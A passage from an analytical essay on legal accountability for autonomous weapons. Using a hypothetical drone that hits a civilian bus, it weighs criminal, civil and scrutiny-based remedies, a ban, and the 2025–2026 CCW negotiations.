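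Accepting recklessness as sufficient for guilt would therefore narrow the gap in some courts without closing it. The commander who read the bad test results could be convicted, but not one whose drone had passed realistic tests. Heller accepts recklessness as sufficient and still finds that some errors leave nobody to convict. Without an agreed minimum accuracy for such software, it would also often be unclear whether the risk was unjustified.

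Bo expects the law to move towards knowledge and risk, and to focus more on failures of supervision. Even then, it would be uncertain whether an attack caused by a software failure is legally the user's *act*. And if nobody can explain why the software targeted the bus, a prosecutor may struggle to prove that any particular decision caused the deaths. A lower standard of guilt also increases the danger of the moral crumple zone, since it is usually easier to show that the operator took a risk than to find out who made the risk so high.

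### Digital subordinates

In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want judges to adapt the existing doctrines without waiting for a new treaty. They focus on software that recommends targets for a person to approve, such as Lavender, which the Israeli army used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Its reported error rate was up to ten per cent, and analysts often spent only about twenty seconds on each target. Scharf and Bazzy propose that courts treat such systems as "digital subordinates" of the people who run them.

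In the drone example, this would change the problem of knowledge most. Scharf and Bazzy favor a negligence standard, which would hold a commander liable for violations the commander "should have known" about, and they stress the duty to seek out available information. Human Rights Watch and the clinic relied on the Yugoslavia tribunal's narrower test, under which a commander who had received no alarming information was not liable for failing to look for it. Under the wider test, a commander who launched the drone without asking for its test results could be liable. Scharf and Bazzy admit that even this standard is hard to apply when nobody can see how a system reaches its results.

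They also move the duty to prevent crimes to an earlier stage. Training a digital subordinate means designing it to follow the law, testing it and correcting its errors, while supervising it means being able to override it. The duty to punish passes to the humans behind the system, so it no longer matters that a machine can't feel punishment. This is a good answer to one objection in *Mind the Gap*, provided one of those humans has done something punishable.

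Scharf and Bazzy are less persuasive on control. They would regard developers, procurement officers and operators as de facto commanders because each controls a different layer of the system. But the tribunals have required the ability to prevent a particular attack, and influence over a design does not provide that ability. A programmer who finished work on the drone a year ago has no power to stop it during an attack.

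Scharf and Bazzy agree that AI has no intent, so even under the new label, a court would have to abandon the rule that the subordinate must have committed a crime. That is a large change for judges to make by analogy, and the Rome Statute forbids them to extend the definition of a crime that way.

Scharf and Bazzy also propose accessory liability. They would treat the AI as a "digital co-perpetrator" and convict people who knowingly contribute to its unlawful attacks. In 2014 the ICC convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, as an accessory to crimes committed during an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had helped to arm the attackers, knowing that they were likely to commit such crimes. However, those attackers were humans with a criminal purpose of their own. If everyone involved with the drone wanted to hit a military convoy, there is no criminal group to assist.

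The case for reform is strongest where a commander ignores known defects. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), calls command responsibility "scarcely applicable" to weapons that operate independently, but thinks it could apply to a commander who deploys one with serious and foreseeable flaws in its targeting software. Prosecutors could more simply treat the commander's own decision to launch as the crime. They would then not have to treat the weapon as a subordinate, but they would need evidence of what the commander knew and a court that accepts recklessness as grounds for guilt.

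## Can civil suits, scrutiny or a ban fill what is left?

Even when nobody has committed a crime, the families of the bus passengers can try to sue. Carelessness can be enough for a civil court, so a commander or programmer might owe damages for a foreseeable mistake without proof that anyone wanted to hit civilians. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic accept that civil judgments compensate victims, deter to some degree and give families some sense of justice. But they think a civil judgment condemns less than a conviction does, and that the families would probably never win a civil suit.

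### Suing the army and the manufacturer

People can sue the American government only where Congress has allowed it, and Human Rights Watch and the clinic identify three exceptions that protect the armed forces. One covers policy decisions, which would probably include the choice of weapon. Another covers combat in wartime, and blocked a lawsuit by relatives of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655. The third covers acts in a foreign country. If the army in the bus case were American and the road were abroad, any of the three could end the lawsuit.

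The company that built the drone is also immune if it designed the weapon to the government's specifications and did not deliberately mislead the military. If it had hidden tests in which the software mistook buses for trucks, it would lose this defence, but it could still rely on a separate immunity from civil claims over acts in wartime.

Even if Congress removed every immunity, the families would have to show that the drone was defective. The deaths alone would not prove a manufacturing defect, which is a production flaw that stops a product from working as designed, because some attacks that kill civilians are lawful and the cause might be a programmer who never planned for a bus on that road. A faulty design is also hard to prove when the software is complex and there is no similar weapon to compare it with. A claim that the company gave too little warning would not help much either,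 because everyone already knows that a weapon that picks its own targets may pick wrongly, and nobody can predict when it will. The families would also need expensive experts for all of these claims.

The point about comparison is the least convincing. An engineer could run rival recognition programs on the drone's own video and count how often each one mistook a bus for a truck. Getting the video would be harder, because the army holds it and may well keep it secret.

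Most of these obstacles have little to do with autonomy. The immunities would also protect the army if a pilot had fired at the bus. Autonomy mainly adds the difficulty of proving that software was defective. The immunities are also only one country's law, and Congress could withdraw them for autonomous weapons.

No-fault compensation, which some have proposed for other autonomous technologies, could let lawmakers avoid the argument over defects. The families would have to prove only that they had been harmed. Human Rights Watch and the clinic reply that this "is not the same as accountability", because, like strict liability, it would neither punish nor deter. Some families would surely prefer a guaranteed payment to a trial they will probably lose. The drawback is that if they have to prove only harm, nobody has to find out why the drone fired.

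### Scrutiny without a defendant

Finding that out is part of scrutiny governance, the third avenue to accountability in PILAC's "War-Algorithm Accountability". It requires no finding of liability and can apply at any stage from design to use. The paper includes it because states and individuals are rarely held liable in practice, and because it treats state and individual liability as insufficient, even together.

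They list several forms of scrutiny. Independent monitoring would let outsiders examine how an army develops and uses its software. Before the drone flew, an inspector could have asked how often its software mistook buses for trucks. States can also develop new norms, including new law, or adopt non-binding resolutions and codes of conduct. In December 2025, for example, the UN General Assembly affirmed in resolution 80/57 that international law, including human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons. The resolution records a shared position, but the passengers' families could not enforce it.

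"War-Algorithm Accountability" uses the phrase "normative design of technical architectures" for building legal limits into the machine. Engineers could make the drone hold its fire when its confidence is below a set level, or have it record what its sensors detected and how the software classified it. The paper also counts self-regulation by the people who make the technology as a form of accountability. In July 2015, thousands of AI and robotics experts and other scientists endorsed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Technologists can evidently act together, although the letter did not commit its signatories to refuse any work.

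By the standard of *Mind the Gap*, none of this adequately replaces punishment. A code of conduct doesn't condemn anyone, and if an audit finds that the drone was poorly tested, a passenger's family still doesn't know that a guilty person has been punished for it. An officer who risks only a critical report may not be much deterred.

Scrutiny produces the evidence that liability depends on. To convict the commander who read bad test results and launched the drone anyway, a prosecutor would need the results, proof that the commander had seen them, and a record of what the drone detected over the road. Without those, the prosecutor could not show that the launch was reckless rather than unlucky. The same records would help the passengers' government argue that the army had neglected its duty of precaution, and help the families show that the software was badly designed.

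This works only if someone was at fault. If everyone took proper care, good records will only confirm that, and the families will still have nobody to blame. But the army might learn enough to ground its other drones before one hits another bus.

A bigger problem is who would do the scrutinising. In 2015 states could not agree even on a voluntary forum for discussing compliance with IHL. The same governments seem unlikely to let inspectors examine secret targeting software. Requirements for logging and testing seem more realistic, since an army wants to know for its own reasons when its weapons fail, though it has less reason to show the results to anyone else.

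When Anderson reviewed the PILAC report in October 2016, he welcomed the approach but left open whether he agreed with its concepts of accountability. There is room to disagree, because under such a broad concept a company that passed an audit might call itself accountable even if the passengers' families had received neither money nor an explanation. PILAC's researchers have kept to the broad approach. Lewis and Wiheba's 2026 paper on humanitarian activities concerns scrutiny more than liability, because the question of whether to rely on AI arises before it has harmed anyone.

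### How a ban would work

Human Rights Watch and the clinic would rather prevent the problem by banning fully autonomous weapons. If no army has them, nobody has to work out whom to punish for what the weapons do. The campaign's more recent argument is slightly different. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots told diplomats in Geneva in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that "meaningful responsibility and accountability" are possible only with meaningful human control. On this view, a ban keeps a person in charge of each attack, and a court can judge that person's decision.

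A ban would do more for the bus passengers than either argument implies. Launching the drone would itself be unlawful, whatever its software did afterwards, so the passengers' government would no longer have to argue about honest mistakes or feasible precautions. If the national laws that *Mind the Gap* recommends made using these weapons a crime, a prosecutor could charge the commander for the launch, which the commander certainly intended. That would avoid much of the trouble with mental elements, which comes from trying to punish someone for an attack nobody chose.

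Some supporters of the weapons would allow them only in limited circumstances, perhaps far from civilians. Human Rights Watch and the clinic answer that such limits would be hard to maintain once armies had the weapons. They add that the weapons would probably spread to irresponsible governments and armed groups. This fear is reasonable, but it also applies to a ban. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and a government that would ignore limits on where it may use a weapon might also ignore a rule against having one.

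*War-Algorithm Accountability* reports two further doubts among people who preferred regulation: that states were unlikely to agree to a pre-emptive ban, and that a ban could sacrifice beneficial uses of the same technology. Defining what is banned also remains difficult, because an army could give a supervisor ten seconds to veto each attack and declare that a human was in control. A ban also would not close the accountability gap that honest human mistakes already leave.

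### Is there a rule already?

A rule becomes customary law only where states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. PILAC's 2016 report, *War-Algorithm Accountability*, found no customary rule specific to autonomous weapons, "at least not yet". Only about two dozen states had endorsed meaningful human control by then.

Support for new rules has grown substantially since. When the UN Secretary-General collected governments' views in 2024, most of those that replied favoured some kind of prohibition or regulation. Midway through the CCW's review conference in November 2026, the campaign Stop Killer Robots reported in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that 98 states wanted a binding instrument.

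That still does not make a customary rule. A government may ask for a treaty because it thinks the law is missing, and several major military powers oppose one. According to a March 2026 Reuters report carried by ThePrint, Russia and the United States were among the states arguing that existing law suffices. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the CCW's expert group, said that others wanted new rules to bridge supposed accountability gaps. The argument of *Mind the Gap* had therefore become one of the reasons governments gave for a treaty, though its critics still disputed it.

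The disagreement is partly about human control. In September 2026 Russia told a preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control. Its statement appears in *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the United Nations' machine-made transcript of the meeting. Austria told the same meeting that differing national interpretations could undermine the law.

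### What the expert group wrote about accountability

The expert group spent three years on a text that might become the basis of an agreement. The accountability section of its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), says that states, warring parties and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Under the draft, states must ensure individual accountability in line with their existing IHL obligations, including by keeping the weapons within a responsible chain of human command. They must also have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may have broken the law. In weaker language, the draft says they *should* provide understandable controls, instructions and training.

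None of this would make it much easier to convict anyone for what happened to the bus. A person isn't necessarily to blame just because the drone can't be. The commander is responsible for the decision to launch, and if that decision was reasonable, the commander has nothing more to answer for. The section also doesn't mention compensation. Its most practical parts, the training and the investigations, are forms of scrutiny governance. But the investigations are internal, so the army that launched the drone would be investigating itself.

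Other parts of the draft would probably do more. Under the draft, states should limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. They should also ensure that it can't significantly change its own mission without human intervention, for instance by learning as it goes. That would rule out the weapon that rewrites its own rules, for which state responsibility is hardest to explain. The draft would also prohibit using a weapon whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit as IHL requires. A commander who launched the drone without knowing how it handled buses would probably violate that rule.

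By July 2026 the draft also required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A prosecutor or a family's lawyer would most want traceability. The ICRC also asked for two stricter rules. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and the other would restrict the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Its example of the danger is a civilian bus that soldiers use for a time but that is carrying civilians again when it is attacked.

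Both rules would probably allow the drone. The army sent it to attack military trucks, not people, and it hit the bus because of a software error. The ICRC's restrictions would make such errors rarer, which is worthwhile, but they would not settle who is accountable for those that still happen. The prohibition in *Mind the Gap* would have barred the army from using the drone at all.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the report still included measures on responsibility and accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also found that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress, but considered it a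 sufficient foundation for negotiating a binding instrument to govern the weapons' use. That is broader than the outright prohibition the organisation wanted in 2015, though its June 2026 briefing on military AI had been broader still.

Turkey accepted the text on very different terms. According to the UN transcript of the session, its delegate said that the text created no new obligations and should not be a step towards a treaty. Turkey added that by accepting the text it was not acknowledging a settled rule of customary law, even where the text uses "must". A government could thus join the consensus and deny in advance that it had agreed to any new rule. PILAC's 2016 finding probably still stands.

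### The review conference of November 2026

The review conference had to decide what to do with the report. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening treaty negotiations (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). But the CCW works by consensus, so one government can block a decision that nearly all the others support. Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). France wanted a mixture of binding and non-binding parts.

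The supporters of a treaty gave way in stages on the last night. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold (2026) of Lex International, a group that advocates for international law, writes that the proposed protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, under the text, states would still negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and all of them had been removed by half past three.

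On 21 November the 128 parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, but they did not say that it would be legally binding. The expert group is to report back in 2028. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the agreement "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. They could get a stronger text that way, though probably without Russia or the United States.

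An earlier argument at the conference may matter more for accountability than the word "negotiate". According to Løvold, one draft would have had the new instrument mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". A clearer statement of the duty to test a weapon could help the bus passengers' government show that the army had breached that duty. But if the army had tested the drone properly and the commander had good reason to trust it, codifying existing law would leave the families with the same difficulties.
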